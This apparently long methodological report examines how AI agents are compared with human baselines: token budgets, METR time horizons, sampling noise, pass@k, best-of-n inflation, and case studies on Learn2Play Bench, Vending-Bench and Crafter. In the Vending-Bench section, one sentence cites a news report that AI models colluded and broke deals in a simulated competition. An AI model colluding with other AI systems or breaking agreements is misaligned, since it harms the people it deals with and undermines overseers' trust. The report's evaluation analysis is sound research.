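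The power law is too imprecise to convert human hours into tokens. Individual tasks vary widely around it, and AISI has checked it only for software and hacking. It also leaves out tasks that no agent solved, some of which may need far more tokens than the trend predicts. AISI illustrates the trend with a one-minute task that takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task that takes millions and a week-long task that takes billions. These figures are only rough orders of magnitude, because with b at most 1, a task 60 times as long needs at most 60 times the tokens.

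### RE-Bench and the changing lead

METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, compared agents and people at several time budgets. It has seven machine-learning research tasks, such as making a training program run faster, and scores the quality of each solution. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts narrowly led, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

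Any one of these budgets alone would have been misleading. Experts may need much of the first two hours to understand unfamiliar code, and they score no points until they have a working improvement. CodeSOTA's catalogue entry *RE-Bench* describes the agents as levelling off after about two hours while the experts kept improving. However, the 32 hours were a total over separate attempts, so the result doesn't show what one person or agent would do in 32 hours of continuous work.

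*WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis of a different benchmark, notes that METR allowed the human experts on RE-Bench to use language models.

The agents of 2024 are now far behind newer models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists pass rates on the same seven tasks, taken from METR's later run logs: 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. These pass rates aren't on the same scale as the original scores, so they can't extend the 2024 curves. They do show that the experts' old lead at long budgets is weak evidence about current models.

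### One long attempt or several short ones

An agent with a budget of B tokens can spend it on one long attempt or on k separate attempts of B/k tokens each. Let F(B) be its chance of solving a given task within B tokens, the token version of the F(H) used for steps. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − F(B/k))ᵏ

Splitting a budget B into shorter attempts is better when the chance that at least one of them succeeds is higher than F(B), the chance that a single attempt with the full budget succeeds. Suppose a full budget gives a 45% chance of success and a quarter of it gives 20%. Four independent short attempts then have a 59% chance of at least one success, so splitting is better. If a quarter of the budget gives only 5%, that chance falls to 19%, and one long attempt is much better. Restarts help an agent that tends to get stuck early on a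 bad idea, but they hurt on tasks that need long preparation.

The formula applies to one task at a time. If an agent always solves the same half of a benchmark's tasks and never solves the rest, its average is 50% however often it restarts, but putting 50% into the formula with k = 4 gives 94%.

McFadyen and colleagues tested dividing the largest budget among ten attempts. The success rate rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 2.8 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models tended to gain less, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

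These results count a task as solved if any of the ten attempts was correct, but in practice somebody has to find the correct one. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), a study of ten models, found that difficulty in recognising the right answer limits the benefit of parallel attempts. It also found that single runs stop improving beyond a certain length. Comparing the best of an agent's ten attempts with one attempt by a person gives the agent nine extra attempts and assumes that its best one is always identified.

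### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), uses human time only to measure how hard each task is. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time humans take to complete tasks on which the agent would succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for two hours, and it is unrelated to any step limit.

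METR mostly hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports about four human attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks without a valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, it used an expert's estimate.

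Agents attempt each task several times, with limits on tokens and time, and METR checks whether the token budget was sufficient. It then fits a curve for the probability of success, p, on a task that takes people t minutes:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The 50% horizon is 2^(α/β), which is 128 minutes if α is 7 and β is 1. At 80% reliability, the same agent's horizon is 49 minutes.

An extra hour of human time doesn't always make a task harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for agents than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

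### What happens to failed human attempts

Measuring task length from successful attempts alone makes hard tasks look shorter. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, after one hour and four hours, and the other two stop after eight hours without finishing. The geometric mean of the two successful times is two hours, so the task counts as a two-hour task. But only half the people had solved it after four hours. An agent that solves half of such tasks gets a horizon of two hours, although four or more would better reflect the difficulty.

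*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated the effect by including the failures, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Horizons double every few months, and that doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The paper did not test whether stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones and could distort the trend as well.

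Other problems inflate the horizon. METR thinks its human times are probably longer than an expert would need, because the contractors lacked the background that people have in their own jobs.

The comparison is also uneven because the agent needs to succeed just half the time, while the human times come only from people who succeeded. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring agents against the success rate of METR's human participants instead, and finds that horizons have grown much faster by that measure.

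### The limits of the horizon and its November revision

METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It also considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the set of tasks it used until mid-2026. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by METR employee Cotra, gives the result for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

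The horizon also depends on the token budget. On its hacking tasks, AISI estimated that the leading models had an 80% horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The horizon rose sevenfold when the budget rose twentyfold. If a lack of tokens had been the only obstacle, AISI's power law would imply at least a twentyfold rise in the horizon, so the agents must also have failed for other reasons.

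Progress looked faster with the larger token budget because newer models made better use of it. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents...*, a news report on the study, gives a doubling time of 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million.

METR's latest revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20, 2026. It adds more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models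 can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

### Reporting a curve over budget

The budget can change both the size of a gap and who leads, so AISI and McFadyen et al. recommend reporting performance as a curve over a range of budgets. Readers can then see whether the score was still rising when the tokens ran out and look up the score at the budget that matches their purpose.

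The obvious objection is the cost of the long runs, although one set can also supply the results for shorter budgets, as with step limits. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550 per model. Human attempts cost much more. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimates that the human baselines for RE-Bench and a related set of METR tasks took several researcher-years of work. Once people are making long attempts, however, recording when each one succeeds adds little to the cost and gives a human curve too.

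Curves are also harder to summarise than scores. McFadyen and colleagues check whether a curve has flattened by calculating its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

If a score rises from 60% to 61.5% over that doubling, the slope is about 5 points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat any slope below 1 point as nearly flat.

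Irregular proposes cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose ten $5 runs produce one success, ten $10 runs produce four and ten $30 runs produce five. The costs per success are $50, $25 and $60, so the middle budget is the most economical, although the largest produces the most successes.

Two curves can also be compared by how long each takes to reach the same level. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants working with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This method gives a single number, but it depends on the level chosen. On RE-Bench in 2024, the agents would have looked faster than people at reaching the experts' two-hour score, but they never reached the experts' 32-hour score within the same total time.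 When curves cross, the scores at two, eight and 32 hours are a better summary than any single ratio.

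## How the number of episodes changes a score

Even when people and agents get the same budget for each attempt, one side may make many more attempts. A human baseline can come from a single game by one person and the agent's score from hundreds of episodes, or the reverse. A score from a few episodes is noisy, and repeated episodes by the same person or on the same task carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Some statistics, such as the best score, also rise with the number of attempts even if the player gets no better.

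### Noise in small samples

Suppose a player succeeds in a share p of episodes in the long run. The success rate over n independent episodes scatters around p, and its typical distance from p is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Episodes | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Where about 95% of measured rates fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 6% to 94% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 19% to 81% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 40% to 60% |

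A player who succeeds half the time will score at most 20% or at least 80% in more than a third of five-episode tests. Halving the standard error takes four times as many episodes.

A gap between two scores contains the noise of both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for two scores that researchers measured separately:

standard error of the gap = √(SE(human)² + SE(agent)²)

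With five human episodes and 100 agent episodes, and a success probability of 0.5 for both, the standard error of the difference in success rates is 0.23. Running the agent for another 9,900 episodes would only reduce it to 0.22, because nearly all the noise comes from the small human sample.

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. It works well with thousands of episodes but badly with only a handful. If a player succeeds in all five episodes, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. Mira found all ten coins in one episode out of five, which gives an interval from −15% to 55%.

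Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals are wrong. They simulated 80,000 small tests with known true success rates and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions per test, the usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval instead:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

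Here p is the measured success rate, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Mira's one success in five gives an interval of 4% to 62%, and five successes in five give 57% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely also did well in the simulations. For Mira's result, it runs from 4% to 64%.

For scores in points or coins, the standard error of the mean is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n. Mira's five 100-step games (4, 4, 5, 7 and 10 coins) have a mean of 6 and a standard error of 1.1. If her mean is used as the human baseline, its error affects every human-normalised score. An agent with 3 coins scores 40% against a baseline of 6, but 52% if the baseline is one standard error lower and 33% if it is one standard error higher.

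### Many games by few people

The formulas so far assume independent episodes. A hundred games by five people don't meet that assumption, because a good player tends to do well in all 20 of their games. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective number of games = total games / design effect

Here m is the number of games per person. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in single-game results that comes from lasting differences between people. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 4.8. The hundred games give about as much precision as 21 games by 21 different people, and at p = 0.5 the standard error is 11 percentage points instead of 5.

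More games by the same five people would hardly help, because the effective number of games can't exceed 5/ρ, which is 25, however many they play. If 20 people had played five games each, the total would still have been a hundred games, but the effective number would have been 56.

Researchers rarely publish ρ for game players. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a guide to studies that assign whole groups of students to different teaching methods, puts most values between 0 and 0.20 but notes a very wide range. One person's games are probably more alike than the results of different students in a seminar group, so 0.2 may be too low. At ρ = 0.5, the hundred games would give less information than ten independent games.

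Whether the correction applies depends on the claim. Twenty games each may well be enough to show that an agent beats these five people. To claim that it beats people in general, researchers have to allow for the chance that another five would have played differently. They can't estimate how much people differ when they have tested only one, as with the professional tester behind the Atari scores and GameWorld's one novice, however many tasks that novice attempted.

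### Repeated runs on the same tasks

The same arithmetic applies to agents, with tasks in place of people. Rerunning an agent is easier than writing new tasks, so researchers often have many runs on only a few tasks or random seeds (the numbers that fix a game's starting state).

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports ρ for agents on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools such as web search. The researchers ran two OpenAI models with search 64 times on each question, and ρ ranged from 0.304 to 0.774. On the 26 hardest questions, GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time and ρ was 0.629.

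That makes 1,664 runs with a design effect of about 41, so they give about as much information as 41 independent questions. Treating all the runs as independent gives a standard error of 1.2 points, but the correct figure is 7.8. Mustahsan and colleagues give the formula that treats every run as independent, although another formula in their paper separates variation between tasks from variation between runs and leads to the larger figure. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers in this way. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, he found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

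When an agent always solves a task or always fails it, ρ is high and a second run on that task adds no information. Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high ρ as good because such an agent is predictable, but it also means that new tasks add much more information than repeat runs. If variation between tasks is five times the variation between runs, 400 runs spread over 100 tasks have a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs on 10 tasks.

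*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the intraclass correlation for a different purpose, to measure how well a single run distinguishes between agent configurations. A high value helps the experimenter here. If real differences between configurations account for half the variation between single runs, they account for 80% of the variation between averages of four runs.

Making an agent less random doesn't necessarily make its score less noisy. Suppose an agent answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly between 0 and 1 across them. If the experimenter makes it always give its more likely answer, each question becomes a certain success or a certain failure. Miller shows that the variance between questions then triples. A score from one run per question is as noisy as before, and repeating the questions no longer reduces the noise.

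Some of the uncertainty about tasks cancels when people and agents attempt the same ones, since a hard task may lower both scores. If r is the correlation between their scores across tasks, the standard error of the gap becomes:

√(SE(human)² + SE(agent)² − 2r × SE(human) × SE(agent))

If the agent and human scores each have a standard error of 5 points and their correlation across tasks is r = 0.5, the gap between them has a standard error of 5 points, compared with about 7 if they were uncorrelated. Estimating r requires human results for each task, so the smaller standard error can't be used if the original study published only an average.

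### Averages, best scores and pass@k

Running more episodes makes an average score more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it, as long as the player stays the same. The score for the survival game Crafter is an exception because it averages success rates with a nonlinear formula. A best-of-n score, the highest among n attempts, also differs because it rises with n.

For tasks with only success or failure, the usual best-of-n measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, it follows the formula used earlier for splitting a budget:

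pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A player with a 20% chance of success per attempt has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and an 89% chance in ten. Even a player with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred.

Researchers who have n attempts at a task, c of them successful, can estimate pass@k for any k up to n by counting the ways of choosing k attempts that all failed:

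pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Mira succeeded in one of five attempts, so her estimated pass@2 is 1 − C(4, 2)/C(5, 2) = 1 − 6/10, or 40%. Putting her measured 20% success rate into the simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)², gives 36%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@2 on average.

For points, the drift depends on how much the scores vary. If they follow a normal distribution, *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a general formula that reduces, for the highest of n scores, to:

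expected best = n × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

The result is in standard deviations above the mean. φ is the normal density, and Φ is the probability of a score below x. Any of the n attempts can be the best, and the other n − 1 must fall below it.

Suppose a person and an agent are equally good, and both average 500 points with a standard deviation of 100. Suppose also that a paper compares the person's best game with the agent's average.

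| Human games | Expected best (standard deviations above the mean) | Person's best | Agent's average as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 500 | 100% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 616 | 81% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 654 | 76% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 751 | 67% |

The agent appears to score a third lower than a player who is no better. If the roles were swapped, the agent would look better for the same reason. The normal distribution is a convenient assumption here. When a few episodes go extraordinarily well, as in many Atari games, the best score rises faster with the number of episodes than it would under a normal distribution. In Coin House, it cannot exceed ten coins.

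### When later attempts build on earlier ones

All of this assumes that episodes are repeats of the same experiment, which isn't true if the player remembers earlier ones. Suppose the coins are in the same places every time, and Mira's scores of 4, 4, 5, 7 and 10 came in that order because she was learning the layout of the house. Her average is then 4 after one or two episodes and 6 after five, so even the average depends on the episode count. An agent that remembers nothing between episodes and always collects 5 coins beats her in the first episode, loses by one coin on the five-episode average, and collects half as many coins as she does in the last episode.

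These comparisons are all valid, but they measure different things. The first attempt shows how well a player handles an unfamiliar game, and the last shows how well the player does after four earlier games. The five-game average mixes the two. The pass@k formula also doesn't apply to her results, because she improves steadily and so her chance of success isn't the same on every attempt.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of learning with 20 new text games whose rules are hidden and often perverse. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Each player gets five episodes of a normal game or ten of a harder one. In half the games, the characters or layout change between episodes but the rules stay the same. Scores are percentages of a reference score for each game, usually the best possible or best known result.

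The study gave the same models different kinds of memory and measured their learning gain, which is the average score over the last two or three episodes minus the average over the first two or three. Kimi K3 gained 0.3 points when it kept nothing from earlier episodes and 16.9 when its prompt included a full record of them. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were −5.1 and 11.4. So whether an agent's five episodes count as five repeats or as one course of learning depends on the harness as well as the model.

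The runs without memory also show how much a best-of-n score can rise without any learning. Kimi K3's scores averaged 31.9, but its best scores from five or ten attempts averaged 54.7, about 23 points higher. For Opus 5, the averages were 36.6 and 53.4, a difference of about 17 points.

### Learn2Play Bench's best and typical players

Learn2Play Bench tested 21 to 30 college students on each game. They used the same interface as the agents and could earn a bonus for the highest scores. Each agent had three trials per game, with no memory carried between trials. In the table, the peak score is the score from a player's best episode, averaged over trials for agents and over the selected people for humans.

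| Player | Peak score | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Best five people in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |
| All eligible participants | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code harness) | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (OpenCode harness) | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini (OpenCode harness) | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |

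Li and colleagues correctly report that the top human players reached higher peak scores than any agent they tested, but the human score of 84.3 reflects two selections. They took each person's best episode, then the highest of those scores in each game. The 84.3 can therefore combine results from up to 20 different people, each included for a game in which they happened to score highest. If people's peak scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of about 25 is roughly two standard deviations above the average.

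For agents, the study takes the best episode in each trial, then averages the three trials. Scoring agents the same way as people would mean taking the best trial of the best configuration in each game. The result would be at least 81.8 and very likely above 84.3, because different agents did best in different games.

The best agents score about twice as high as the average participant, on both peak and average scores. Only one configuration, GPT-5 Mini with OpenCode, had a lower peak score than the average participant. However, participants needed to finish only their first episode to be included, so some human peak scores may come from fewer attempts than the agents had, which would lower those scores.

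The 84.3 figure is the right one to use as evidence that people can work out these rules. It is weak evidence of how a randomly chosen student would do against Claude, and the students do much worse in that comparison.

Li and colleagues explain the top players' lead partly by their willingness to try new strategies. After a drop in score, the top three people in each game set a new personal best in the next episode in 13 of 39 cases, or 33%. The agents did so in 52 of 238 cases, or 22%. Even if every case were independent, the gap would have a standard error of 8 points and a 95% interval from about −4 to 27 points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the cases aren't independent. They also picked these people for their high peak scores, which favors players who set new records. The difference may be real, but these results don't establish it.

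### Vending-Bench and its single human run

A human sample can be as small as one run. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models run a simulated vending machine business. The player starts with $500, pays $2 a day, orders stock by email and sets prices. The score is net worth at the end. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. One person with no prior knowledge of the task played once, for five hours, through a chat interface. They completed 67 simulated days and finished with $844.05.

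| Player | Runs | Mean net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | 5 | $907 | $369 |
| Person | 1 | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | $594 | $439 |

The person ranks third by mean and first by worst run, but the ranking by worst run is close to meaningless. If a person and a model were equally good and equally erratic, the person's only run would be the lowest of the six only one time in six, so it would beat the model's worst run five times out of six. Backlund and Petersson point out that five runs gave the models more chances of a bad result. They still expect people to vary much less, because every model had runs that went wrong and the participant thought bankruptcy very unlikely however often they played. They may well be right, but one person's opinion of their own consistency is weak evidence.

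The models' means are also unreliable. Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. Since the other two ended at $500 or less, the three successful runs must have averaged over $3,300. Three successes in five give a Wilson interval of 23% to 88% for the success rate, so another five runs could have produced a very different mean. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, nearly all the profit came from a single good run. If its true chance of a good run is one in five, about a third of five-run tests would contain none. Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and worst run are identical to the cent, which suggests only one of its runs was included in the results.

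The episodes also differed in length. The person had a limit of five hours, while the models had a limit of 2,000 messages, which let o3-mini reach day 222 in its longest run. The person's episode was censored, because they were still selling when it stopped on day 67. At their average of about $5.14 a day, they would have passed o3-mini's mean and taken second place on day 80, 13 days later.

The later version of the test has longer runs but does not include a human run. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs the business for a simulated year, and its score is its average money balance over five runs. For comparison, the test's developer, Andon Labs, estimates that a good human strategy would earn roughly $63,000 a year, assuming about $206 a day for 302 days.

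The estimate isn't a human baseline in the sense used here, because no person has earned this amount in the simulation. It shows how much room for improvement the designers see, and it avoids the noise of a single run. But it has no episode count or standard error, and nobody knows how many people would find the strategy. Epoch AI describes top models as capturing only a small fraction of "skilled-human performance", a stronger claim than an estimate can support.

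Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports an average final balance of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. That is 18% of the estimated $63,000, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Opus 5 was competing with two other models for customers, and the estimate is for a machine without such rivals.

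## A worked case: the Crafter survival game

Crafter is a small survival game modelled on Minecraft. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced the game along with results from human players, and researchers have compared agents with those results ever since. Later papers tested language-model agents in shorter games, over fewer episodes and sometimes with a different scoring formula. Hafner also published the human success rate for every goal in the game, so we can calculate how much some of these differences matter.

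### The game and its two measures

Each episode takes place on a new random map, and the player sees only the nearby part of it. The player has to find food and water, sleep, fight off zombies and skeletons, and gather materials for tools. The game has 22 achievements, each counted at most once per episode. Some, such as collecting wood, take a few steps, while others require a long chain of earlier tasks. Collecting a diamond, for example, requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron.

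An episode ends when the player dies or after 10,000 steps. Strong players can survive for most of that time. For *CrafterDojo*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) trained expert programs on a fast copy of the game and recorded 20,000 episodes, which averaged 7,887 steps. The programs did nothing in about half of those steps, so a long game doesn't necessarily mean much progress.

One of the two measures Hafner reports is the return, which is the average number of points per episode. A player gains 1 point for each achievement, loses 0.1 for each health point lost, and gains 0.1 for each one regained. Players can't finish with more health than they had at the start, so the return is either equal to the average number of achievements per episode or less than one point below it.

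The other measure is the Crafter score. If sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the player unlocks achievement i, then:

score = exp(mean of ln(1 + sᵢ) over the 22 achievements) − 1

The logarithm gives rare achievements a lot of weight. Raising one success rate from 0% to 1% increases the score slightly more than raising it from 50% to 100%. Hafner chose this formula to favor agents that explore widely over those that perfect a few easy tasks.

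Two players with the same average number of achievements can therefore have very different scores. A player who unlocks each of the 22 achievements in half of its games scores 50%, while one who always unlocks the same 11 and never the other 11 scores 9%.

### Five experts and 100 games

The human data come from five experts who had the game's instructions and several hours of practice. They played 100 recorded games in total and unlocked all 22 achievements in five of those games. Their score was 50.5% and their return was 14.3. Hafner describes the data as an estimate of human performance that is separate from the benchmark.

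Some of the individual success rates are surprising. The table compares them with those of random play and of DreamerV2, a program that learned Crafter by trial and error.

| Achievement | Experts | Random play | DreamerV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 100% | 24.4% | 92.7% |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 78% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Wake up after sleeping | 73% | 93.6% | 92.8% |
| Plant a sapling | 24% | 44.6% | 84.4% |
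| Collect a diamond | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Eat a grown plant | 8% | 0% | 0.1% |

The experts planted saplings about half as often as a player who pressed buttons at random. They clearly could plant them, so they probably forgot or didn't bother. If they had collected a sapling, planted one and woken up in every game, their score over all games combined would have been 57.4% instead of 52.0%. The human score therefore underestimates what the experts could have done.

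The published human figures are also slightly inconsistent. The 22 success rates add up to 13.9 achievements per game, but the reported return is 14.3, and the return can't be higher than the achievement total. The discrepancy is small, but it matters when an agent's return is close to the human one.

### Three procedures in one table

*SPRING* (Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023) added a language-model agent to the comparison. Its harness gives GPT-4 information from the source text of Hafner's paper. Software describes the screen in words, and GPT-4 answers nine questions before each action, such as which goals matter most and whether it has the materials for them. The three rows below come from the paper's results table, except for the last column, which this report adds.

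| Player | Score | Return | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5% | 14.3 | 100 games after several hours of practice |
| SPRING with GPT-4 | 27.3% | 12.3 | 5 trials without training, in games of up to about 500 steps |
| DreamerV2 | 10.0% | 9.0 | Score: all games during training. Return: games near the end of training |

DreamerV2 starts untrained and has one million steps to learn. Its score covers every game it plays during those steps, including the early ones when it played badly, whereas its return covers only the last 100,000 steps. Its success rates add up to 7.8 achievements per game over the whole of training, but by the end it must have been unlocking at least 9.0. The experts' practice games, by contrast, didn't count towards their score.

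Wu and colleagues report that SPRING beat DreamerV3, the best learning agent in their table, by 88% on the score but by only 5% on the return. Part of the difference between these two margins comes from the extra weight the score gives to rare achievements. Another part probably comes from DreamerV3's early games, which lower its score but not its return.

The table lists how many training steps each agent had, with "N/A" for the humans, but it has no caveat about the length or number of the human games.

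*World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (Liu, Huan and colleagues, 2024) includes the same human row as an additional reference, again without such a caveat. Its agent, DLLM, learns by trial and error while GPT-4 suggests goals. After five million steps, DLLM's return of 15.4 was above the experts' return, but its score of 38.1% was well below their score.

The two results are compatible. An agent that always unlocked the same 16 achievements and never the other six would average more achievements than the experts, but its score would be only 27.7%.

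### Why fewer games mean a lower score

Unlike an ordinary average, the Crafter score tends to rise with the number of games, even when the standard of play stays the same. An expert typically unlocks about 14 achievements in a game. In a score calculated from one such game, 14 success rates would be 100% and eight would be 0%, giving 17.9%. The same standard of play gives about 52% over a hundred games, because the expert misses different achievements in different games.

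In mathematical terms, the score is a concave function of the success rates: a rate that comes out too low reduces the score by more than an equally large error in the other direction raises it. Take eating a grown plant, which the experts did in 8% of games. The exact rate contributes ln(1 + 8), or 2.20, to the sum of logarithms. Now suppose a researcher estimates the rate from ten independent games:

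| Successes in ten games | Probability | Estimated rate | ln(1 + rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 38% | 10% | 2.40 |
| 2 | 15% | 20% | 3.04 |
| 3 or more | 4% | 30% or more | 3.43 or more |

The expected contribution is about 1.50 instead of 2.20. For this one achievement, that is enough to lower the experts' score by 1.7 points.

The same calculation for all 22 achievements shows how the experts would typically score over different numbers of games, assuming that their published success rates are exact and their games are independent.

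| Games used for each score | Typical score for the same play |
|---|---|
| Very many | 52% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 5 | 40% |

The human score of 50.5% includes some of this effect. To treat people and learning agents alike, Hafner randomly split the 100 games into five groups of 20, calculated a score for each group and averaged the five scores. Scoring all 100 games together gives 52.0%.

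This effect lowers the score on average, unlike the chance errors that a standard error describes, so averaging the scores of many small groups of games doesn't remove it. The remedy is to pool the games before calculating the score.

This effect is small for learning agents. A training run of one million steps, with at most 10,000 per game, includes at least 100 games, and usually many more because the agents die early. The effect is largest for language-model agents. If each of SPRING's five trials was a single game, the experts' comparable score is about 40%, and their lead over SPRING shrinks from 23 points to about 13.

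The return has no such bias. On the human-normalised scale, SPRING reaches 53% when measured by score and 84% when measured by return.

### Achievements that the step limit rules out

In Crafter, a shorter step limit can only reduce the number of achievements a player unlocks. Eating a grown plant is the clearest example. The player has to plant a sapling and protect it, and Hafner notes that it may not be ready to harvest until many hundreds of steps later. An agent can't unlock that achievement in a 150-step game, however well it plays.

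If a limit rules out m achievements and the agent unlocks all the others in every game, its score is:

highest possible score = 101^(1 − m/22) − 1

| Achievements out of reach | Highest possible share of achievements | Highest possible Crafter score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 95.5% | 80.9% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 65.4% |
| 3 | 86.4% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 81.8% | 42.6% |

Losing one achievement out of 22 lowers a perfect score by 19 points. If a short limit also ruled out the diamond, the iron pickaxe and the iron sword, even a perfect player would score 42.6%, less than the experts' 50.5%. How often a skilled player could reach those three within 150 steps depends on the map, and the published success rates don't show when the experts reached them.

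A ban on eating plants would lower the experts' pooled score by much less, from 52.0% to 47.0%, because they rarely ate any.

An agent can score zero on an achievement for reasons other than the step limit. Placing a stone is easy, but SPRING never did it because the paper it learned from didn't present it as useful. If SPRING had placed a stone in every game, its score would have been about 34% instead of 27.3%. That difference is larger than the number of points the experts would lose from the ban on eating plants.

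SPRING's games lasted around 300 steps and at most about 500. That seems to have been long enough to grow a plant at least occasionally, since Wu and colleagues list eating a plant among the achievements that SPRING unlocked more than ten times as often as earlier agents. They put the maximum cost at $270 per game, based on nine questions per step at $0.06 each. At that rate, a full 10,000-step game would have cost $5,400.

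### Other language-model agents, 2023 to 2026

Later tests of language models on Crafter changed the procedure again, and most of them also changed the measure.

| Test | Length of a game | Games | Input | Measure | Human row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPRING | About 300 steps, at most 500 | 5 trials | Text and information from Hafner's paper | Crafter score and return | Hafner's experts |
| SmartPlay | Limit of 10,000 steps | 10 | Text, a manual and the last 5 steps | Achievements added up over all steps | Three players of its own |
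| BALROG | On the order of 1,000 turns | 10 | Text, with or without an image, and the last 16 observations | Share of achievements | None |
| craftaxlm | 30 model calls, about 150 steps | 10 | Observations through an interface for language models | Crafter score | None |
| *Better, Faster, Stronger* | Limit of 2,000 actions | 30 in each of 3 runs | Text, the full history and learned skills | Share of achievements | None |

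*SmartPlay* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) is the only one of these papers that kept the original step limit. It tested language models on six games and collected a new human baseline. Three people who knew the games well, including some of the researchers, played one game of Crafter each. They averaged 2,680 points, while two versions of GPT-4 scored 700 and 846. The paper reports the GPT-4 scores as 26% and 32% of human performance.

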